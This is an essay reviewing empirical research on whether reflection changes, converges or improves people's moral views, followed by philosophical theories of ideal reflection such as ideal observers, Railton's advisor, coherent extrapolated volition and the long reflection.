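In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the organisers of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Either many supporters had changed their minds, or they had died and been replaced by younger people with different views. Reflection by adults could directly explain the decline only in the first case.

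A panel study, in which interviewers return to the same people, can separate these possibilities, but it needs more than two interviews. Someone who gives a different answer the second time may have changed her mind, but she may also have misread the question or been in an unusual mood. A third interview helps, since a real change of mind should last longer than a misreading or a mood.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. On what they call the active updating model, a person's answer is her previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since:

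yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

On the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, U, and events push her away from it only for a time:

yₜ = U + vₜ

If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If their dispositions are settled, the first two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

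E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are, and α is a constant. The important number is φ. A value of 0.5 gives the two earlier answers equal weight, so there is no sign of lasting change, while a value near 1 means changes tend to last.

They applied the test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same people three times over four years, in panels running between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview. Instead 147 did, which Kiley and Vaisey count as evidence of lasting change in about 18 people. The true number may be nearer 37, because only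 the people whose change was temporary should be split in half. Both figures are less than 2 per cent of the sample.

This question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, including many about race, gender and civil liberties. They estimated that lasting change occurred in under 1 per cent of the sample on most questions, and in no more than 5 per cent on any. Where age made a difference, the people still changing were usually 30 or under. Gay rights were the main exception among moral questions. All six items showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana grew in the same years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

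The method can miss some real updating. Errors in recording answers hide some of it because they look just like passing changes of opinion. If everyone in the country moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it. The method also follows people for only four years, a short part of a life.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same questions with a method that used more of the data and treated each panel separately. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of 536 comparisons and active updating in 16 per cent, with the rest unclear. Only three items favoured updating in every panel, and none was a moral opinion: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

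Longer studies give a somewhat different picture. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) examined 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found that people do change lastingly over their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers having asked whether people change rather than how much. Its analysis of 609 items from seven surveys found that change within a person is common but generally small. Such change was less common among American college graduates than among other Americans, which one would not expect if education made adults more willing to revise their views.

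Moral opinions may be especially hard to change. In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) note that an attitude tends to survive a direct challenge when the person holding it sees it as moral.

Most people in these panels probably spent little of those four years examining their views on abortion, so the results show how seldom such views change in ordinary adult life but leave open whether sustained reflection would change them. Rehren and Blunden's indirect effect of reasoning could also work through the young, who grow up with a conclusion that their grandparents never accept. The panels are still evidence against the direct effect, at least among adults.

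### Intelligence and liberal attitudes

Even if adults seldom revise their moral views, people who reason well might form better ones in the first place. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, looked for such a link in a representative sample of 7,070 British people born in 1970. The participants took intelligence tests at age ten, and at thirty they answered questions about race, working women, social freedoms and the democratic political system. Their answers correlated closely enough that the researchers treated them as measures of one underlying trait, which they described as liberal and antitraditional. Children who scored higher on the tests tended to have more liberal and antitraditional attitudes at thirty. The researchers call the association strong, and it was similar for men and women.

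The tests came first, so adult opinions cannot have affected the scores. But the word "enlightened" in the title presupposes that the liberal answers are better, which a correlation cannot establish. Trust in the political system, one component of the trait, is not obviously a moral achievement either.

Prejudice is a more promising measure, since few people defend it. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (2012), Hodson and Busseri analysed two British samples totalling 15,874 people and found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood. Conservative ideology largely mediated the link. One sample was the 1970 group that Deary and his colleagues had already used, so the studies only partly confirm each other.

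Most earlier studies had asked about a narrow range of disliked groups. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, used a wider range and a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People with lower cognitive ability scores were more hostile to groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, and to groups whose members have little choice about belonging, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores expressed more dislike of groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. Overall, people with high and low scores were about equally biased.

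This undermines the idea that intelligence makes people generally more tolerant. But the two sets of dislikes may still differ morally. Disliking people for a doctrine they have chosen to preach can be a response to something they do, unlike disliking them for their ancestry. Someone who accepts that distinction can still think the higher-scoring respondents had the better pattern of attitudes, but on the basis of a moral argument rather than the test scores. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that the measure of ability was essentially a vocabulary test, which limits what the scores can show.

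### Education, class and conformity

Intelligent children tend to stay longer in education, and universities may teach liberal attitudes or surround students with people who hold them. Deary and colleagues found that educational qualifications accounted for part of the association between childhood intelligence and adult attitudes, while the social class of people's jobs accounted for none of it. So intelligence may improve moral views partly by helping people get into places where others hold those views, which is different from working out the views for oneself.

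Education comes after the childhood test, so intelligence can influence later opinions through it. Family background is a different problem because it comes before both the test and education. Parents with many books and liberal opinions may give their children both a large vocabulary and liberal opinions, which would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing siblings would deal with some of this, since they share parents and usually a neighbourhood. *Does Lower Cognitive Ability Predict Greater Prejudice?* says that worries about confounding, particularly by education, long kept psychologists away from the subject, but argues that the link with prejudice is well documented. That seems fair for the groups researchers usually ask about, but the link still needs an explanation.

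Conformity is the explanation most damaging to the hopeful reading. Clever people may be better at noticing which opinions are respectable and repeating them to interviewers. Wodtke (2016) compared white Americans' verbal ability with their views on race. Those with higher ability were less likely to express prejudice against Black people and more likely to accept racial equality in principle, but no more likely to support a range of policies meant to achieve it. The differences in prejudice and principle also appeared only gradually, as what white Americans could respectably say changed.

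If ability gave people independent insight into racial injustice, the ablest should have stood out most when the injustice was worst and prevailing opinion most mistaken. Wodtke's results suggest something closer to the reverse. The gap between principle and policy may have an innocent explanation, since a person can sincerely want equality and doubt that a particular programme will achieve it. Such doubts do not so easily explain when the ablest stood out.

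### Motivated numeracy

Greater ability might even make some errors worse, by making people better at defending what they already believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this idea against the more familiar view that people disagree about public risks because they reason badly or know too little science.

In one study, American adults saw a table of results that is easy to misread. In such a table, 200 of 250 patients who used a skin cream might improve, compared with 45 of 50 who did not use it. Many more users improved, but the cream looks harmful because their rate of improvement was lower, at 80 per cent against 90 per cent. Some participants saw a table about a skin cream, while others saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. The handgun table was arranged for some participants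 so that the ban appeared to work and for others so that it appeared to fail.

When the table was about a skin cream, participants who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When it was about a gun ban, people were also more likely to read it correctly if the correct reading suited their political side. Kahan and colleagues report that this gap between the political camps was widest among the most numerate. They concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, working through the numbers carefully only when their first impression is unwelcome.

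Later experiments have given mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 western Europeans with questions about immigration. They report that people again reasoned less well when the evidence went against their politics, but they did not find that the highly numerate were more polarised. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* likewise reports biased reasoning, but no extra bias among the highly numerate. In an email that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) published, Kahan objected to that study's claim of a failed replication, arguing that its sample was smaller and its participants varied less in numeracy and politics, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

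The objection has force against a small study, but it becomes less persuasive as failed replications accumulate. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the analysis was fixed in advance, and a 2023 study designed with the earlier complaints in mind. The paper also questions whether Kahan's result, even if real, shows that people reason from a wish to protect their side. Someone who sincerely expects gun bans to fail has an ordinary reason to look twice at a table that seems to show they work.

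The claim that cleverer people are more biased is therefore doubtful. There is better support for the weaker claim that being good with numbers does not reliably free people from political bias. But this claim concerns a factual question, whether a policy reduced crime, and it bears on moral views only because people often base those views on such facts.

### Minds outside the human range

Research on exceptionally able people addresses these questions near the upper limit of human intelligence. Vanderbilt University (2014) describes a group, followed for almost thirty years, who as seventh-graders had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, at least 630 in the verbal part, or both, on a test that Americans usually take before college. These scores put them in the top one in 10,000. Reviewing work on the very gifted, Lubinski (2016) reports "vast differences" in the pursuits they care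 about and in how hard they want to work at them. Highly able people evidently have very different aims, but the aims studied were mostly careers and interests, so this is not direct evidence about whether their moral views converged.

Extending any of these findings to minds far more capable than the most gifted humans is risky, because a relationship that holds within a narrow range may fail outside it. Someone who had measured water only between 20 and 80°C would know that it expands slightly as it warms, but would have no reason to expect it to boil. Intelligence tests make the problem worse because they mostly rank people against other people. A score in the top one in 10,000 shows how rare a person is but does not measure how much more she can understand, so researchers cannot simply extrapolate from such scores to a mind that outranks everyone.

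People of very different ability also have much the same emotions, spent years depending on adults, and usually want others to think well of them. If bright British children became liberal adults because they did well at school and took on their classmates' opinions, the effect depended on their caring what classmates thought. A far more intelligent mind without that concern could show no such tendency. Disappointing results call for the same caution. Vocabulary does little to reduce dislike between groups, but this is no evidence that a mind able to hold all the relevant facts at once would be equally partisan.

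These studies are even weaker evidence about new kinds of value. The questionnaires had people accept or reject a fixed list of attitudes, and researchers had chosen every item because they already understood it. A respondent who had begun to care about something in a way unlike love, respect or any other familiar attitude could not have reported it, because the questions covered matters such as divorce, obedience and trust in government.

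## Experiments on moral reasoning and studies of moral philosophers

Surveys record the moral opinions people already hold. In an experiment, researchers can give some people an argument, or time to think, and compare them with similar people who got neither. Researchers can also study moral philosophers, who have spent most of their careers thinking about ethics.

Reflection might change people's moral views, bring them closer together or make them better, and people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. If a lecture on animal suffering persuaded half its audience to give up meat and irritated the other half into eating more, it would change people's views but drive them further apart. If every member of a committee came round to the same cruel policy, their views would converge but become worse.

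### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reviewed the evidence on whether ethics classes affect what students do. He found little beyond two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but they were too few to settle the question.

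Schwitzgebel later ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes the test, which began with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. For one week, about half the discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

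About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity groups. The effect lasted at least several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, and most of the decline came from many students each buying a little less meat.

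The result is open to doubt because the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random, and all the teaching assistants who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. A second measure, based on restaurant vouchers, showed no difference, although only a third of the students used theirs. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups. She added that if one class could produce the change, another nudge might reverse it.

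The three researchers then ran a second study, with 730 students, to see whether the film or the vegetarian teachers had been responsible. This time every group studied Rachels's article, about half of them also watched the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer report in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) that agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and that the film made no detectable difference. Receipts from 113 of the students showed that meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, but it did not fall among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The decline was about the same whether or not the teacher was a vegetarian. It looked larger among students who had seen the film, but there were too few receipts to be sure.

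How long such effects last is uncertain. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of the students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But Jalil's team published a longer follow-up in *Nature Food* in 2023 and reported a reduction that was still present after three years.

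It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the argument. Schwitzgebel suspected after the first study that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason played a larger part. The second study supports their view, since neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher was necessary. But classmates also influenced one another. At the end of each class the researchers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who did ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One teacher saw a student stand up and announce the decision to pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Opinions also predicted purchases only weakly, with a correlation of −0.13 in the first study, so some students may have changed what they bought for lunch even though their opinions stayed the same.

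These experiments are good evidence that a short course of reading and discussion can change moral views, but they show almost no convergence. In the second study, the students' average answer moved by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, while the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers were, fell only from 1.66 to 1.61.

Whether the students' views improved depends on whether Rachels is right. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think that people in rich countries should eat less factory-farmed meat. This gave them a standard for judging improvement before they began, which they could not have got from the receipts. Singer's article on charity, which many philosophers also admire, did not have the intended effect. Students who read it were less inclined than the meat groups to say that they would avoid spending large sums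 on luxuries. They may have resented the argument or realised how demanding it was.

### Comparing cases and reasoning behind a veil

A teacher who assigns an article gives students a conclusion and the reasons for it. Other experimenters have changed only how people approach a case and let them reach their own conclusions.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people who see one case at a time approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each action kills one person and saves five. Philosophers often defend the difference with the intention principle, according to which intending someone's death as a means is worse than merely foreseeing it.

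Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, had people consider the two problems together. Many then gave up the intention principle. Some decided that acting was right in both cases because it saved more lives, and others that it was wrong in both because it meant killing someone. This is a small instance of the search for reflective equilibrium, and the participants' views became more consistent. But people who had agreed about each case when they saw it alone now disagreed, because there are two ways to treat the cases alike. A defender of the intention principle would say that both groups had made their views worse.

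John Rawls proposed a different exercise, in which people look for fair principles for a society by imagining that they must choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, applied the idea to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first said what they would want a decision-maker to do if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. In the footbridge problem, a person equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man, and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. The participants who had done this exercise then judged the ordinary dilemma, as did a control group who had not.

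People who had reasoned behind the veil more often chose the utilitarian option, the one that does the most good overall. This was true in the footbridge problem, a medical dilemma, a policy choice about self-driving cars and a decision about which of two charities should receive real money. Huang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as that thinking about anyone else's point of view would have had the same effect. But participants gave their verdicts soon after the exercise, so the experiments did not test whether the effect lasted.

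Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, go further and argue that the results support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. This seems hasty, because someone who thinks it wrong to push the man will say that the exercise led people astray by having them compare their chances of survival and ignore what the pusher would be doing to him. Some people may also give utilitarian answers because they mind less about harming others. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* examines whether people who readily accept such sacrifices also care more about distant strangers, or would give up their own lives to save a greater number, and the answer, as the title indicates, is largely no. This objection has less force against the veil experiments, where an exercise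 in impartial thinking produced the shift, which extended to charity.

A study from the Covid-19 pandemic gives better evidence of improvement. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this, but those who first imagined not knowing their own age tended to support it. The result was the same in two online studies, of 414 and 1,276 people. People who disagree about the policy can still agree that nobody's answer should depend on which policy would save her own life. By that standard, the older participants who imagined not knowing their age reasoned better, whatever the right policy is. The exercise also brought older and younger participants' answers closer together.

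Impartial people need not agree on a principle, however. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would give priority to the worst off and reject utilitarianism. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes studies in which 2,508 people played an online tree-harvesting game. Some players had much poorer positions than others, and participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off player or maximise the group's total harvest. People who did not yet know their position chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. The veil led people to favour the greatest total in one set of experiments and the poorest player in another. Its effect seems to depend on the choice people face, which makes it more useful for removing bias than for deciding between moral theories.

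### A weekend of deliberation

Most of these participants thought alone and for a few minutes. In September 2019 the organisers of "America in One Room" brought a random sample of registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend. They held a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after discussing an issue at length. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the 523 people who finished with a control group of 844 who stayed at home.

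The participants read balanced briefing papers on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in groups of about 13 with a moderator who gave no opinions, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. At the end they rated 47 proposals in private. The organisers did not ask them to reach agreement or hold public votes, so participants had less reason to conform.

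Some of the changes were very large. Over the weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply, though on a few, such as the Green New Deal, they ended slightly further apart.

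Some of this narrowing might have happened anyway. The researchers chose the 26 proposals because many people had given extreme answers, and a person who answers 10 out of 10 can only stay there or come down. The control group had the same chance to drift back towards the middle but hardly moved. When Fishkin and his colleagues allowed for such drift, the parties had still converged significantly on 20 of the 26.

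The remaining 21 proposals, which are mentioned less often, divided the parties less sharply, and the parties came significantly closer on only five of them. Discussion seems to narrow disagreements that people have picked up from their party without hearing the other side, and to have much less effect on other disagreements. Many of the changes also concerned facts. Democrats who became less supportive of a national minimum wage of $15 an hour were worried that it ignored local conditions, which doesn't suggest that they cared less about the poor.

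The convergence did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average moved 1.17 points to the left over the weekend, but ten months later it was only 0.34 points from where it had started. Across all five subjects, the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes in people's answers are temporary. The weekend did have a lasting effect on political engagement, and a year later participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted.

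Fishkin and his colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that people naturally drift back to their earlier views once they return to their usual friends and news. That is a reasonable defence of using the poll to advise a government. The drift is more worrying for moral progress, because the participants' new views did not last in ordinary life. It would help to know whether the people who drifted back had found a fault in the reasons for their new views or had merely forgotten those reasons.

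The researchers measured how opinions changed and converged, but not whether the new opinions were morally better. They found that participants learned more about the issues and that each party's supporters rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. Both are promising signs about the quality of the discussion, though people can be well informed and friendly and still agree on something unjust.

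### What a career of reflection does

Moral philosophers have spent years reflecting on moral questions. If reflection makes judgements more stable, their judgements should depend less than other people's on accidents such as the order in which they read two cases. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public pairs of cases like the trolley and footbridge problems, and varied which came first. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed.

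In a second paper in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue. The result raises a problem for reflective equilibrium, because two people who adjust their principles to the same cases might settle on different principles if they consider the cases in a different order. Still, philosophers don't approach an online questionnaire the way they approach writing a book, and these trolley cases may be unusually hard to judge.

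Researchers have also studied whether reflection improves philosophers' conduct, which it might do even if their verdicts on odd cases remain unstable. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on donating to charity, giving blood, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers, among other things. They also looked at which professors had joined the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that ethicists showed no sign of behaving better. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated part of this research with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and reached the same conclusion about most kinds of conduct.

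Eating meat is an exception to the general pattern, because ethicists' opinions on it do differ from those of other professors. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, which summarises the American survey, reports that almost 60 per cent of ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophers and about 20 per cent of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in what they said they ate. In the German-speaking sample, however, ethicists disapproved more of eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

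Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two explanations for why an hour's discussion can change what students buy when a career in ethics does so little. People tend to behave much like those around them, so a class may change what students think their peers find acceptable, while an ethicist has the same colleagues and canteen whatever she concludes. Or philosophers may have made whatever changes they were going to make while they were still undergraduates. Ethicists also chose their subject, which weakens the comparison between professors in a way the classroom experiments largely avoid. If people who find it hard to behave well are especially drawn to ethics, studying it could have improved them without making them better than their colleagues.

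The 2020 PhilPapers survey, conducted by David Bourget and David Chalmers, is the best evidence on whether philosophers converge. Of the philosophers who answered the question about moral theories, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, was favoured by 32 per cent, and consequentialism by 31 per cent. Respondents could choose more than one theory. Asked whether there are objective moral truths, 62 per cent leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism.

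The philosophers surveyed agreed more about cases than about theories. In the trolley problem, 63 per cent would divert the trolley and 13 per cent would not, so philosophers with rival theories often reach the same verdict. But most people outside philosophy would divert it too, so the agreement may owe little to philosophical training. The survey shows that long study has not brought philosophers to one theory but, as a single survey, it cannot show whether they are moving closer together, since they may have begun their careers even more divided.

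### What a longer test would need

A defender of reflection can fairly say that nobody in these studies had good conditions for it. The students had 50 minutes, the people behind the veil had a few minutes alone, and the voters in Dallas had a weekend for five large subjects. Philosophers have decades, but they do much of their work alone, and their profession rewards them for defending an original position. Conceding that their rivals were right would give them little to publish.

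This reply is strongest against the veil experiments and weakest against the evidence from philosophers. Philosophers may write alone, but colleagues, students and referees criticize their work throughout their careers, which is more criticism than most people could expect under any realistic scheme for improving moral thought. Their incentives are a better reason to discount this evidence. If journals reward disagreement, a lasting split between theories is weak evidence of what the same people would conclude if they had nothing to gain from disagreeing. Anyone who discounts the disappointing results because the reflection was too brief should also discount the encouraging ones from Riverside and Dallas.

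A better test would last for years and pay people to take part. To avoid the self-selection that affects studies of ethicists, researchers could recruit twice as many volunteers as they had places for, assign the places by lot, and follow the rest as a control group. Participants would need time to read and argue, and they would get no reward for reaching or resisting agreement. Researchers would also have to keep in touch with them for several years afterwards, since the views participants formed in Dallas had mostly faded within ten months.

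To test convergence, the researchers would need several groups that never met, drawn from different countries and starting with different opinions. Each group would need to take the cases and readings in a different order. If the groups arrived at similar views anyway, conformity within a group could not explain the agreement between them. If groups with similar members settled on different views, that would suggest that people's views depend as much on the course of their reflection as on how long they reflect.

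Improvement is the hardest outcome to measure, because researchers cannot grade the answers without first deciding who is right. They could agree beforehand on faults that people of most moral outlooks recognise, such as factual mistakes, verdicts that depend on the order of the questions, and policies that happen to suit the person recommending them. The ventilator studies already test for the last of these. Fewer such faults would be evidence that people were reasoning better, but would not show whether they were right about meat or ventilators.

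## Theories of ideal reflection and whether it would converge

Several philosophers hold that what is right or good is whatever an idealised judge would approve of, or whatever a person would want after reflecting with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. On these theories, a change of view is an improvement if it brings someone closer to the result of such reflection. But different people might reach different results, in which case there would be no single standard of moral improvement for humanity as a whole.

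### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Roderick Firth set out the best-known early version in 1952, proposing that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone involved, and has no stake in the outcome or special attachment to anyone, but is otherwise a consistent and normal human being. Firth's definition gives everyone the same answer only if all such observers would react alike. Richard Brandt soon objected that two people could meet every condition and still react differently because of how they had grown up.

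David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), replaced the impartial observer with ordinary people in better conditions. He argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning with the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. By valuing a thing he meant wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value smoking. To find out whether monastic life is good, a person should imagine living it as completely as she can, and then see whether she wants to want it. Lewis left open who "we" are. If people would differ even under these conditions, values would be relative to some narrower group.

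Peter Railton's theory treats a fully informed and rational version of a person as that person's advisor. A person's good is what this advisor would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, thinking about what he would want in that position, would want his uninformed self to want clear drinks. To get from a person's good to moral rightness, Railton asks what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

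Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He also used an example to explain why the ideal self should give advice and not simply set an example to follow. A squash player who has just lost is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to keep his distance. Smith makes the strongest claim about convergence. He thinks that when people argue about what someone has reason to do, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in those circumstances. If that assumption is false, he concludes, there are no such reasons. Lewis's theory, unlike Smith's, could still hold if people turned out to diverge.

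### Ideal reflection for humanity

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea from one person to everyone. He was asking what goal to give a machine powerful enough to remake the world, given that its programmers' moral views would probably contain serious errors. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. If they agreed on little beyond preventing hunger and disease, the machine would do little else.

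Toby Ord and William MacAskill would have people do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, and then take time to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill defends a similar proposal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ordinary life would continue during this long reflection. People would postpone only choices that close off others, such as settling distant galaxies under one set of values.

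The economist Robin Hanson has objected that enforcing the wait would take something like a world government, since so many people would have to be held back for so long. A body with that much power might also refuse to give it up, or steer the discussion towards conclusions that suited it. MacAskill recognises part of the problem, which is that humanity would have to make some institutions close to permanent to stop anyone from making one set of values permanent.

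It is also unclear which choices are irreversible. If a language dies out or a generation has few children, nobody can undo it later, yet a long reflection could hardly forbid either. People will also have to act on some moral questions before they are answered. Farmers will go on raising animals, well or badly, while philosophers discuss what animals are owed. The people reflecting would also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments, since communities with more children would supply more of the next generation's participants. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some ideas might spread because they are catchy and then discourage people from ever reconsidering them.

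These objections are strongest against a formal worldwide pause. A government can still avoid closing off options when preserving them requires little sacrifice, and it can protect people who argue for unpopular views. But these modest measures would not guarantee the ideal conditions the theory describes, and the participants might still never agree.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

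Lewis's and Railton's theories need a judge who knows what very different lives are like from the inside. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls a problem that he, Connie Rosati and others raised for such theories in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose a woman wants to compare all the first kisses she might have had. After a few, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

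Whole lives are even harder to compare, because someone who has spent years in a large city cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has never known anything else. In his earlier work, Sobel considered removing her memories after each life and restoring them all at the end. But those memories would include many judgements made from incompatible points of view, and she would still need some way to weigh them. Rosati argued that taking in so much would also change a person's character. It is not obvious why the changed person's wishes should determine what is good for the original person.

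A larger memory would not solve this problem, since some experiences depend on not having had others. But the objection is weaker against modest comparisons. A nurse who has worked both day and night shifts can say which she prefers, even though she had already worked one when she started the other. Sobel himself still regards theories based on informed desires as the most plausible accounts of well-being.

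### Enoch's question

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires create value should care about idealised desires. He compares idealising desires to replacing the weak battery in a watch. People replace the battery because they want the watch to match the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to correct someone's desires if they are meant to track an independent truth about value, but theories on which desires create value say that there is no such truth.

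If people's actual desires determine what is good, the theory gives implausible results, because people often want things that turn out to be bad for them. Using idealised desires instead gives better results, but Enoch suspects that the theory's defenders added the idealisation only to get those results. The one response he allows is to admit that ordinary moral thought assumes independent values, and to offer idealised desires as a replacement for that assumption.

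Sobel thinks the defender has a better answer. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. On his view, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Information improves her desire by making it respond to what the marriage would really be like, which is an ordinary fact about her future and involves no independent truth about value. He compares the procedure to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. Organisers who neither know nor care which flavour will win might still have the taster clear her palate between flavours and try them in a different order each time.

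Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does seem to have explained why information matters, but he was defending a theory of what is good for a person. Theories of moral rightness usually idealise more than a person's information. Firth's observer must also be impartial, and Smith's advisor must also make his desires coherent. A selfish man who knows exactly how his selfishness affects others already has an accurate picture of what he wants, so the ice-cream test gives him no reason to become impartial.

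### Choosing a procedure

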